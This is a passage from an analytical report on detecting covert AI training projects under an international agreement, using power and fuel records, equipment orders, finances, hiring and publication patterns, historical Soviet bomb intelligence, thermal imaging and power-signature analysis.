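The number is almost certainly higher now. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates that 403 very large data centres in the United States alone used 68 to 99 terawatt-hours, or 1.5 to 2.2 per cent of the country's electricity. If that is one year's consumption, the average site drew 19 to 28 MW. The average does not show how many sites are above 10 MW, but probably at least a few hundred are, unless a few very large sites account for most of the total. The range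 depends on assumptions about how heavily the sites were loaded, which suggests that the estimate was not based on meter readings.

Outside the data-centre industry, cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI data centres in electricity use. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mining sites in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. Their combined capacity could power nearly eight million H100s, leaving aside cooling. If an owner replaced a mine's machines with AI chips, its monthly electricity consumption might not change at all.

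Koopmanschap and Barten add smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical works and large hospital and university campuses to the list of steady users. A steady load of 10 MW therefore hardly distinguishes a hidden cluster from these sites. Even if the 403 data centres and 137 mines were the only other candidates in the United States, a hidden cluster would be one of 541 sites.

Other resource flows can test some of the innocent explanations. The draft agreement suggests inspecting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. An investigator could begin with deliveries. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter that draws 130 MW should produce more than 200 tonnes a day and need a steady supply of raw material. If few lorries or trains come and go, the site is probably not a working smelter. A cryptocurrency mine is much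 harder to check this way because it has no physical product.

### When a site generates its own electricity

A data centre with its own power plant may not appear in utility records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a relatively easy way to evade power monitoring at any scale. They also expect that policies encouraging data centres to generate their own power could make off-grid sites normal. The lack of a grid connection would then be a weaker warning sign.

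The generators still need fuel, and different companies keep records of it. The figures below assume that the generators turn 40 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity and that a road tanker carries 35,000 litres.

| Electrical load | Diesel per day | Natural gas per day |
|---|---|---|
| 13 MW | 78,000 litres, or two to three tankers | About 75,000 cubic metres |
| 130 MW | 780,000 litres, or about 22 tankers | About 750,000 cubic metres |

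The larger site would almost certainly need a gas pipeline, so its gas supplier would have much of the information that the electricity supplier lacks. Two or three tankers a day at an industrial estate would attract far less attention. Turbines and exhaust stacks are also visible from above, as they were at xAI's site in Memphis.

Wasil and colleagues mention placing a data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption could look like the plant's own electricity use. In that case, it would be useful to compare the fuel going in with the electricity coming out. If a plant burns enough gas to generate 500 MW but sends only 370 MW to the grid, 130 MW is unaccounted for. Poor maintenance could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

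Nuclear power is the main exception, because a naval reactor can run for years without new fuel. Scher and Thiergart count at least 100 reactors in the US Navy. Few states have such reactors, and a company could hardly acquire one unnoticed, so this exception mainly weakens evidence about those states.

### Which equipment orders are informative

An order for equipment is most useful to an investigator when few companies make it and few customers other than data centres want it. Often only one of these conditions holds. Large transformers come from a limited number of factories, usually to order and after a long wait, so an investigator could trace them fairly easily. But most of the buyers are utilities, factories and solar or wind farms, so an order for one is weak evidence of a data centre. The comparison below of the main types of equipment is a judgement.

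| Equipment | How easy to trace | Who else buys it | Value of an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Fairly easy | Utilities, factories, wind and solar farms | Early sign of scale, weak on type |
| Large gas turbines | Easy, since very few companies make them | Power companies, oil and gas firms | Early sign of scale, weak on type |
| Chillers and diesel generators | Hard, with many makers and dealers | Hospitals, hotels, offices | Weak unless the order is very large |
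| Liquid cooling for server racks | Moderate | Supercomputing centres | Fairly strong on type |
| Fast network equipment for linking AI chips | Moderate | Supercomputing centres | Fairly strong on type |

The last two rows are the most specific to AI, because ordinary web servers seldom need either. But an order doesn't show whether a cluster is hidden or declared, and the absence of an order is only weak evidence that there is no hidden cluster. Scher and Thiergart note that some of the newest AI chips require liquid cooling, but some H100s are air-cooled and later high-performance chips might be too.

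Baker and colleagues suggest that public statements and private documents from data-centre suppliers could help reveal hidden sites. A listed supplier might tell investors about a large order without naming the customer. Its internal files would be far more useful, since they normally include the equipment's rating, a delivery address and the date an engineer went to switch it on. Service contracts may matter most, because whoever ends up with a resold chiller will probably need spare parts and repairs, and those requests can reveal where it is now.

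The draft agreement would have authorities collect several years of sales records from chip makers and from server companies such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. Foreign inspectors would examine only samples of these records. The draft argues that even a classified government programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That seems right for Nvidia chips, but less so for a Chinese project that buys Huawei chips. China also has its own makers of transformers, chillers and generators, and foreign investigators have no right to inspect their records.

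### What a cluster costs

In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, or about $31,000 each. At that price, 10,000 would cost roughly $310 million. Megaspeed's reported imports averaged a similar price, about $34,000 per chip. The building, power supply and cooling plant would cost extra.

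Drawing 13 MW for a year uses about 114 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour costs $9 million, only 3 per cent of the price of the chips. Financial investigators should therefore look mainly for the original purchase of the chips, a large sum paid over a fairly short period. A project that rents its computing leaves a series of smaller bills instead.

The cost of a given computing capacity also falls more slowly than its power demand. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing capacity a dollar buys grows by about 1.3 times a year. After three years, the same capacity would need about 46 per cent of the original money but only 24 per cent of the original electrical power. If both trends continue, spending will become more useful relative to power demand as evidence of a cluster of a given capacity.

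### What banks can report

Banks in many countries must tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering or other crime. In the United States, they send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury. A bank knows who paid whom, how much and when, and it usually knows something about the customer's usual business. It does not normally know what goods were actually shipped.

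Such reports are therefore best at catching payments that don't fit the customer. A $50 million payment to a server maker should look odd to any competent bank if it comes from a two-month-old trading company with no staff. The same payment from an established cloud company would not, even if the company intended to use the servers for an undeclared project. Wasil and colleagues propose that governments compare financial data with customs records. The comparison could expose a shipment that the buyer paid $60 million for but declared at the border as $6 million of computer parts.

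Wasil and colleagues expect violators to use shell companies. If many companies each buy a small share of the chips, no single payment stands out, because 200 H100s cost about $6 million, an ordinary sum for a business to spend on computers. Investigators would then have to show that the buyers are connected, mostly through evidence of who owns and runs them. Fraud, tax evasion and sanctions-busting can produce the same pattern.

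### Why a state budget can hide what company accounts cannot

Auditors check that a company's large assets exist, lenders and shareholders ask what those assets will earn, and a tax office may dispute how the company has recorded them. A medium-sized firm would therefore struggle to explain $310 million in missing cash or in computers that serve no customers. The largest cloud companies could hide such a sum more easily, because they spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and their accounts don't list chips by site or by use. If such a company puts existing chips to undeclared use, there may be no new spending to find.

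A state can keep the budget line secret. The United States publishes the total for its national intelligence programme, more than $70 billion in recent years, but not the details. Chips worth $310 million would be less than half of one per cent of that. A state also needs no commercial reason for the purchase and can pay domestic suppliers through banks that it controls. It may accept waste, too. Scher and Thiergart judge that a state that wanted to violate an agreement could easily afford a 30 per cent higher cost for, say, a training run spread over 20 data centres. An analyst therefore can't rule out a dispersed project just because it would be uneconomic.

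A state's spending on AI is hardest to hide when the money leaves the country. A ministry can classify its budget, but a foreign chip maker, shipping company or bank still keeps its own record of the sale. If the state can buy everything at home, foreign financial records may contain nothing useful.

### Scale and timing, but seldom purpose

Suppose investigators obtain complete records for one site, showing that a company ordered transformers in January 2025, paid $310 million for servers that December, and has used 9.4 gigawatt-hours a month since March 2026. They can estimate the site's size and history well, but they can't tell whether the servers are developing AI, because the records would be the same if the servers only answered customers' questions. Contracts occasionally state the purpose, as in some of the Chinese procurement notices that C4ADS examined, but a buyer with something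 to hide would presumably state a harmless one.

Electricity records are better at ruling out a large training run than at proving one. A run of 10^25 operations on H100s, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed for the 29-day example, takes about 9 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling. A site that has used only half a gigawatt-hour since it opened could not have completed that run unless its chips were about 18 times as efficient as H100s. If efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, such chips would arrive about six years after the H100, no earlier than 2028. This assumes the site has no generators of its own, and it could still have done a small part of a run spread across many sites.

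## Organisational evidence: people, companies and publications

Electricity bills and invoices rarely reveal what a project's chips are for, but the people who work there usually know. Organisational evidence consists of the traces a project leaves when it recruits, manages, pays and isolates those people. Outsiders can observe many of these traces from abroad at little cost. Most also have innocent explanations, because ordinary companies compete for the same specialists and keep secrets too.

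### Hiring, departures and restrictions on staff

| Trace | What it might mean | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of specialised hiring | Somebody is assembling a team | A new product; lay-offs at a rival |
| Unexplained departures | Researchers have moved to an undisclosed employer | A start-up that has not launched; a contract that bars work for competitors; illness |
| Researchers stop publishing | Their work has become secret | Commercial secrecy; promotion to management |
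| New security clearances | The work is classified | A defence contract that merely uses AI |
| Limits on travel | The staff know something sensitive | Fear of poaching or theft of trade secrets; visa trouble |
| Shell company | The real buyer wants to stay unknown | Tax, liability, or a quiet purchase of land |
| Procurement notice | An institute is equipping a project | Ordinary research |

An advertisement for "AI engineers" is almost useless as evidence, but one for somebody who can keep thousands of chips working on one training run is more informative, because few employers need that skill. A single departure is also weak evidence, but if a dozen people with complementary skills leave different employers within a few months and none of them names a new one, somebody is probably building a team. The team could still belong to an ordinary start-up rather than a hidden project, although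 start-ups normally announce themselves within a year or two because they need customers.

A clearance requirement suggests that a government is the customer, but accountants at a defence contractor may need clearances too. Travel limits are most informative when they apply to one group and not to neighbouring groups. If a government restricts every AI researcher in the country, the restriction doesn't help identify a hidden project.

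Western intelligence services relied heavily on evidence of Soviet recruitment when they tried to follow the Soviet atomic bomb project after 1945. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a declassified CIA article by Lowenhaupt, describes how they began by finding out which German scientists the Soviet Union had taken. This was difficult because Soviet officials were recruiting many hundreds of Germans and Austrians for many different programmes. By the end of 1945 the services had identified well over a hundred technicians recruited for atomic work, grouped around a few well-known scientists.

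The leaders' earlier careers gave some idea of what the programme involved. Nicolaus Riehl, for instance, had manufactured uranium metal in Germany. But their careers were not a reliable guide to what each group would do next. It was a surprise to learn in 1947 that the physical chemist Max Vollmer was working on heavy water, a material used in some reactors.

### Front companies and procurement notices

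Typical signs of a front company are a recent registration, no visible staff and an address shared with many other firms. Legitimate subsidiaries set up to own a single building often look the same, so a link to the real user is much better evidence. The link might be a shared director or telephone number, or an employee who has worked for both.

One such link in the Soviet case was a Lieutenant Colonel Sidenko, who handled the German scientists' letters at the atomic programme's Berlin office until the summer of 1946. That December a P. M. Sidenko, presumably the same man, joined Amtorg, the Soviet trade mission in New York. Amtorg did a lot of ordinary business, so its name on an order was weak evidence of a link to the bomb project. Once analysts had connected Sidenko to the project, they could examine his group's purchases. They identified about $3 million of goods that seemed to be for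 the project, including machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste.

The Berlin office also arranged purchases of several million square feet of very fine nickel mesh a year. The CIA found that at least one shipment went to a Moscow warehouse that a defector had already connected to the atomic programme. That connection identified the programme as the user. The mesh's specifications suggested that it was meant as a barrier for separating uranium isotopes, the only use analysts could think of for it in an atomic programme.

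The buyer's name in a procurement notice is usually more reliable than the stated purpose, because a supplier has to deliver to somebody but nobody may ever check the purpose. For example, one of Sidenko's colleagues told American manufacturers that he wanted fine wire mesh "for electronic equipment".

### Flyorov and the silent journals

The classic case of inferring secret work from a lack of publications is that of Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. In 1942, while serving as an officer, he looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to Scientific Russia's short biographical note, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.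 He was right about the Western work, as the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began that year.

Flerov's letter may have had less influence than the story suggests. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Högselius and Klüppelberg recount in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies had reported the British and American efforts shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. According to the Wilson Center, both Soviet scientists and these intelligence reports led Stalin to decide, in late 1942 or early 1943, to start a small programme.

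The silence was nevertheless strong evidence that somebody was withholding results, because fission was new and exciting and physicists were racing to publish first. Most also disliked secrecy on principle. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret*, a history of the episode, that Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" when his colleague, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, proposed keeping fission work secret in early 1939.

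The gap in publications was weaker evidence of a bomb project. Szilard and his friends wanted to keep fission results from Nazi Germany, whether or not anybody in America was building a weapon. They won over several laboratories and the editor of the *Physical Review*, but a French team published anyway. The physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only in 1940. A reader who noticed the gap in early 1941 and reasoned as Flyorov did would have inferred a large bomb project more than a year before one existed.

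Szilard himself made a shakier inference. In January 1939 he learned of a telegram from Paris that described the physicist Frédéric Joliot's experiments as secret, and he assumed they concerned fission. Joliot was turning to fission, but he began his fission experiments only after the telegram's addressee had left Paris. Weart could not establish what the message referred to, and Szilard may well have reached the right conclusion from irrelevant evidence.

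### Would the inference work today?

AI companies now have a commercial reason to withhold details of their research. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. A researcher who joins such a company may publish nothing about frontier models for years.

Suppose that 90 per cent of researchers who join a hidden project stop publishing within a year, compared with 5 per cent of other researchers in a typical year. Stopping then has a likelihood ratio of 18. If 60 per cent of those who join commercial laboratories also stop, the ratio among people who have left universities for industry is 1.5. These figures are invented, but stopping probably is weaker evidence of a hidden project among people who have moved to industry. Flyorov's inference relied on nearly everyone in the field wanting to publish.

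A halt in publishing should still be a useful sign of hidden work where researchers normally publish. University careers depend on papers, so it would be odd if a whole academic group stopped publishing at once, gave up its conference places and took no new students. It would be odder still if no company had hired the group and no product appeared.

An international halt on AI research would make it much less informative when researchers stop publishing. Scher suggests that inspectors might review sensitive papers before publication, which would delay or stop some lawful ones. Scher also guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. Most researchers who stopped publishing would then be obeying the law.

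Continued publication is also weak evidence that a scientist isn't doing secret work. A Soviet defector known as "Gong" had worked under a Professor Petrov in 1947 on porous metal membranes for separating uranium isotopes. Petrov published papers in 1947 and 1948 on what he called "skeleton catalysts". Lowenhaupt notes that these were made by exactly the method Gong described for the membranes, and that their pores were about the right size. The papers described the technique openly but did not reveal that it was being used for isotope separation.

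### CSET's watchboard

To notice that somebody has gone quiet, analysts need a record of who was active before. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, built a pilot version of such a record for China. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe a database and a prototype "watchboard", a tool for following a set of warning indicators over time. They wanted to help analysts record and perhaps forecast developments in Chinese AI.

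The database covers people, institutions and research in three areas: mainstream machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and brain-computer interfaces. It draws on open sources, many in Chinese. The report also lists indicators and search keywords. The initial list describes work at about 30 organisations, which the researchers chose based on professional standing, achievements, published research and declared intentions.

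Several organisations had openly said they were working towards general AI. In 2017 a national laboratory led by the search company Baidu announced that it would build a research platform for general AI. In 2021 the research arm of the online retailer Alibaba announced a model with a trillion parameters (weights) and said it aimed to make it the world's leading model for artificial general intelligence.

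*Tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese phrase for artificial general intelligence, can mean either AI that matches human intelligence or AI that is merely useful for many tasks. An analyst who always translates it as "artificial general intelligence" will overestimate how many groups are trying to build a human-level system. The phrase has probably become a weaker sign of that aim since 2022, as general-purpose models have become ordinary products.

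The list shows who was openly working towards general AI, so it is evidence of purpose but not of concealment. Its selection criteria also favour organisations that publish and announce their plans, which a hidden project would avoid doing. Hannas and colleagues accept that they may have missed an important development in a provincial laboratory, or one "hiding in plain sight". The watchboard is probably most useful as a baseline. If a listed group later stopped publishing, an analyst would at least know what its members could do.

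### Whistleblowers and interviews

An insider can report a project's purpose directly, and Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects. The proposed scheme would offer secure and anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Its model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state project would be unlikely to pay a fine, so rewards for exposing one would need another source of funding.

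Interviews can reach people who would not come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. To prevent misconduct by interviewers, Scher suggests that the home country of the researcher being interviewed might oversee the conversation. But if that country runs the hidden project, a denial in front of one of its officials would be almost worthless as evidence. A neutral observer might protect the researcher without this problem.

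Scher also proposes research into lie detection. The CIA requires all its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. If few of the people tested worked on a hidden project, most of the alarms from even a fairly good test would be false, as in the search of 20,000 buildings.

Rewards and asylum also give people a reason to invent stories, and a rival government might plant a false witness. A defector's fabrications helped make the case for invading Iraq in 2003. Investigators therefore need to separate what witnesses saw from what they heard from others, and look for records that the witnesses could not have influenced.

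Some of the Soviet testimony passed this kind of test. Adolf Krebs, a German scientist whom Soviet officials had flown to Moscow against his will, defected in 1947. He reported that Riehl's group was producing uranium metal at Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. Factories use calcium to make uranium metal, and the CIA later obtained a shipping document for three railway wagons of it bound for a post-box address in Elektrostal. Gong named Kikoin as a deputy director of a Moscow laboratory. A Colonel Kikoin had recruited an expert on isotope separation in Germany in 1945, which made Gong's description of the laboratory's work more credible.

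### How fast secrets leak

The more people know a secret, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this idea into a formula:

L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

L is the probability of at least one leak within t years, N is the number of people who know, and p is each person's chance of leaking in a year, whether accidentally or deliberately. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year, and the formula uses it as the average number of leaks a year.

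Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets, assuming each had reached a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld syphilis treatment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
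| Misleading forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

For a hidden AI project with 1,000 people, the lowest value of p gives an expected 0.0041 leaks a year, or 0.0204 over five years. The probability of at least one leak in those five years is therefore 1 − e^(−0.0204), or about 2 per cent. The highest value of p gives about 66 per cent.

The headcounts explain much of this range. Grimes counted the entire NSA staff as knowing about PRISM, while acknowledging that far fewer probably did. If only 1,000 did, the same method gives a p of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and the chance of a leak from the AI project rises from 2 to 44 per cent.

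An opposite bias makes p too high for secrets in general. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, since nobody can count the ones that didn't. Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's point that the people who exposed the three secrets were not conspirators themselves. But they did work for the institutions involved, so nearby colleagues as well as project staff could expose a hidden project.

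The mathematics has weaknesses too. *Correction* (Grimes, March 2016) fixed the equations for cases where the number of people changes, though this doesn't affect the calculation above. Little Atoms questions the assumption that each person's chance of leaking stays the same for years. The formula also caps expected leaks at one a year, so even a secret shared by a million people has a 5 per cent chance of surviving for three years. The model is useful for showing how much depends on N and p, but its results are a poor basis for judging any particular project.

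### Exposure to the public and discovery by a spy

Grimes's model covers leaks that expose a secret, but not discovery by outsiders. An intelligence service can recruit one insider or read the staff's letters without the public learning of it. Soviet intelligence knew about the American bomb project years before the newspapers did. A project's long absence from public view is therefore poor evidence that a rival government is unaware of it.

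A public leak does not always settle the matter. Hagen points out that experts and journalists often disbelieve confessions and leaks, sometimes for good reason. A government with better evidence may be unable to publish it without endangering its source.

Intelligence services also miss very large secret programmes. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* reports that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme before the first test in August 1953. It had only assumed, correctly, that the Soviet Union was working hard on such a bomb.

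### Monitoring the researchers

An agreement might restrict research as well as chips, because better algorithms and data would otherwise allow progress to continue. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* explains that restrictions on research are harder to verify than those on chips, because early experiments need few chips and a valuable discovery may be a small piece of knowledge that is easy to pass on.

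Some features of research help investigators. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers eventually need more computing power to test them. Researchers also benefit from keeping notes, which a search could uncover. Scher proposes international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge the host country has agreed to, and sting operations to catch people willing to join a covert project or rent chips to one.

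Organisations with the relevant skills would have to declare themselves and accept closer monitoring. Scher's suggestions include:

- auditors who work full-time inside the organisation, like the government inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978
- monitoring software on work devices, and secure offices where staff can't bring their own
- registration of research plans before the work begins
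- AI tools that check code for prohibited research and report only suspected violations
- signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no prohibited research is under way

The signed statements would be cheap but, as Scher concedes, ineffective against a highly competent violator. Registration could provide better evidence. If inspectors later found unregistered prohibited research, the organisation could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules.

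This evidence depends on people doing the research. AI companies are trying to automate it, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of it by the time an agreement takes effect. A project with a dozen staff and thousands of AI agents would do little hiring and have few potential whistleblowers. Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people.

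### Privacy and suspicion by nationality

The number of people under surveillance would depend on who counts as a relevant researcher. Scher cites estimates ranging from thousands for technical staff at frontier AI companies to tens of millions for all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. Reading the work messages of a few thousand volunteers in a sensitive profession is very different from reading every programmer's. Scher warns that governments could misuse the stronger measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Automated checks that pass only suspicious cases to a human would reduce the intrusion, if inspectors could trust the software.

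Monitoring can also lead to suspicion of people because of their nationality. The US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to counter economic espionage. Several of the initiative's cases against academics collapsed, and the department ended the programme after critics argued that it had encouraged suspicion of scientists of Chinese origin.

Nationality is also poor evidence. A hidden project in China would employ mostly Chinese researchers, but every open laboratory there does too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Treating every German scientist in the Soviet Union as a bomb-maker in 1945 would have been useless, because many worked on other things. Analysts made progress by following individuals with specific skills. Suspicion of a whole nationality may also discourage the people best placed to report a hidden project.

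### What the scientists' letters left out

By 1947 Western intelligence had a fairly good picture of what the German groups were doing and who was in charge. Krebs had named the Soviet general who supervised them. The Germans' letters home also provided information, although Soviet censors had removed anything technical. Several writers mentioned the same child's death in an accident with matches, which showed that they lived in the same place. One group wrote so much about the weather that British analysts compared its letters with Soviet weather charts. In 1951 the analysts used this comparison and a traveller's account of a train journey to place the group within 20 miles of Kyshtym, where a reactor had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

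Yet the test of that bomb in August 1949 surprised the analysts, because plutonium production was much further along than they had suspected. The names, skills and superiors of a hundred technicians had helped them understand the Soviet programme's purpose and control, but had revealed very little about its output. One of the few clues to its scale was an order to a German factory for 30 tons of pure calcium a month, enough to make 60 tons of uranium metal. The size of an AI team is similarly weak evidence of how many chips it uses, since 40 researchers could be using 1,000 or 100,000.

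## Operational evidence: signs that the machines are in use

Operational evidence consists of traces that appear only while a system runs, including heat, the pattern of its electrical load, data traffic, and anything a model does on other people's computers. Heat and power draw can show whether a team's chips are running, which the team's size doesn't. If an operator switched everything off, a satellite photograph taken the next day would still show the cooling plant and substation, which are facility evidence, but the heat and electrical load would be gone.

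Timing therefore matters more for operational evidence than for the other families of evidence. An analyst can look up a five-year-old photograph of a building's foundations, but can only know how much heat the building gave off last March if an instrument recorded it at the time.

### Heat from orbit

In January 2026 SatVu, a company that sells satellite images of surface temperature, released one of a large bitcoin mining campus in Rockdale, Texas. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the image has a resolution of 3.5 metres and distinguishes working chillers and transformers from dormant ones. At that resolution, a building of 2,000 square metres covers about 160 pixels. The thermal sensors on the public Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres across, so the same building would fill a fifth of one pixel and its heat would blend into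 its surroundings.

A single thermal image of a warm site is weak evidence because the sun also heats roofs and tarmac. Repeated satellite passes are much better evidence, and can show roughly when the heat began. Equipment that is still warm at 3 a.m. in January must have its own source of heat. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a sales page, claims that the change from construction to operation is often visible days or weeks before a public announcement.

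The same page advertises monitoring in any weather, which is hard to believe because clouds block thermal infrared radiation. Clouds cover about 67 per cent of the Earth's surface on average, according to *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026). If a site had average cloud cover, and cloud on each pass were independent of the others, five passes would give at least one clear view about 86 per cent of the time, and ten passes about 98 per cent. But clouds can persist for weeks in some places. Thin cloud also makes the ground look cooler than it is, so one cool reading doesn't show that a site is idle.

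Thermal images are less useful for estimating capacity because they record temperature rather than power. A cooling tower that evaporates water can look cooler than a dry chiller that removes the same amount of heat.

The Rockdale image also shows that heat can reveal activity without revealing its purpose. The warm equipment served a bitcoin mine, but people knew this from the owner's business, not from the heat. AI chips drawing the same power would have warmed the same equipment. Heat also cannot distinguish training from serving users, because tonnes of metal and coolant take minutes to warm up or cool down, far too slowly to track second-by-second changes in the chips' work.

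### Why training makes the load pulse

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in lockstep. Each chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results, and none can begin the next step until this is done. They draw close to their maximum power while calculating and much less while exchanging results, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each step.

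*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports power measurements from a large production run on H100s. The power draw varied mostly at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, warn that the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts at the largest scale.

Estimates of how far the load drops differ a lot. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* assumes a fall of around 30 per cent in its simulations, whereas *EasyRider* (2026) says that large clusters may shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in fractions of a second. At a 13 MW cluster, the load would swing by about 4 MW in the first case and 10 to 12 MW in the second. Software probably explains part of the difference, since some programs exchange results while the calculation continues. Training also has less regular pauses, for example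 after a fault or while the system saves a copy of the model.

Serving users doesn't produce a comparable rhythm in power use, because requests arrive at different times and the servers keep adding new ones to the batch as they finish old ones. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) suggests that the power swings may also be smaller because fewer servers work in step.

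Over longer periods, the load from serving varies more than the load from training. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady load from hour to hour, lasting from several days to several months, while the load from serving follows users' daily and weekly habits. A flat hourly record is still only weak evidence of training, because a site that serves several continents or processes documents in bulk overnight might have one too.

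This contrast applies best to the initial training of a model on large amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Generating attempts is inference, so a cluster used mostly for this stage may look more like one serving users. A test for lockstep training could therefore miss a substantial part of modern AI development.

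### Which differences survive at a distance

A 13 MW cluster might run at full load for 70 per cent of each second and at 9.1 MW for the other 30 per cent. A meter that records hourly averages will show a steady 11.8 MW, the same as for a factory that draws 11.8 MW all day. The meter measures the total electricity correctly, but the hourly average hides the changes within each second.

The ratings below are judgements about large training runs.

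| Observation | What it records | Value for telling training from serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal satellite | Whether equipment is warm | Almost none |
| Hourly electricity readings | Daily and weekly cycles | Weak |
| Fast instruments on the grid | Swings at large sites | Moderate, if nothing has smoothed them |
| Fast meter at the site | The rhythm of the whole load | Strong in simulations |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Individual stages of the calculation | Strong, but only for that chip |

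A site meter must take readings often enough to follow the load's cycle. If the load pulses once a second and the meter takes one reading a second, every reading falls at about the same point in the cycle and the load looks flat. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* finds that the meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection falls to 33 per cent.

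Existing instruments may not be good enough. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Meta data centre routinely measures rack power, averaging it over a second and logging it every few seconds. Those logs are probably not adequate for this purpose, so an inspector would need to install a suitable meter.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

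The pulse of a real run is not perfectly regular, because one overheated chip or congested cable can slow every other chip for hours and change the pulse's frequency. A simple test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of simulated runs when the frequency was stable, but only 23 per cent when it drifted by about 0.4 cycles a second.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* borrows a better method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the load varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for a path through the slices that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about too much:

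score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of slices

The strength at each point is the logarithm of the power at that frequency divided by the median for the slice. The program tries every possible path and keeps the best score. Training produces a high score because one strong frequency persists, even if it drifts. Serving produces only scattered peaks, and a path that follows them incurs the penalty repeatedly. In one example, serving scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

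When operators did not try to disguise the load, the method detected at least 96 per cent of simulated recordings of training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without training. With 288 five-minute recordings a day, an honest site would still cause about three false alarms daily if inspectors tested each recording separately. Combining the recordings into one test solved this problem in the simulations, where only 3 of 2,000 honest sites triggered an alarm in a day.

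Those results give a likelihood ratio of nearly 100 for training against ordinary serving, but the ratio could be close to 1 against other regular loads. Processing documents in large batches or sending requests at fixed intervals can produce a similar cycle. The power controls on one A100 chip produced their own oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second. A site permitted to do small training runs would also set off the alarm, and the rhythm alone would not show how large a run was.

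Nobody has yet tested the method on a real facility's meter. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers had to build their own model of serving and have not checked it against measured loads. The false-alarm rate is therefore less certain than the detection rate. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying chips' work from power use alone would be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to defeat the test, but they think it could be feasible with temporary access to the code.

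### Measuring a single chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements from only one chip, an Nvidia H200. They clamped a probe around its power cables and made 930 five-second recordings at ten million readings a second while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A program trained on recordings of some of the models distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy when tested on the rest.

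Training was recognisable mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights, a step that inference lacks. Power dips because the update depends on moving data in and out of memory rather than on arithmetic.

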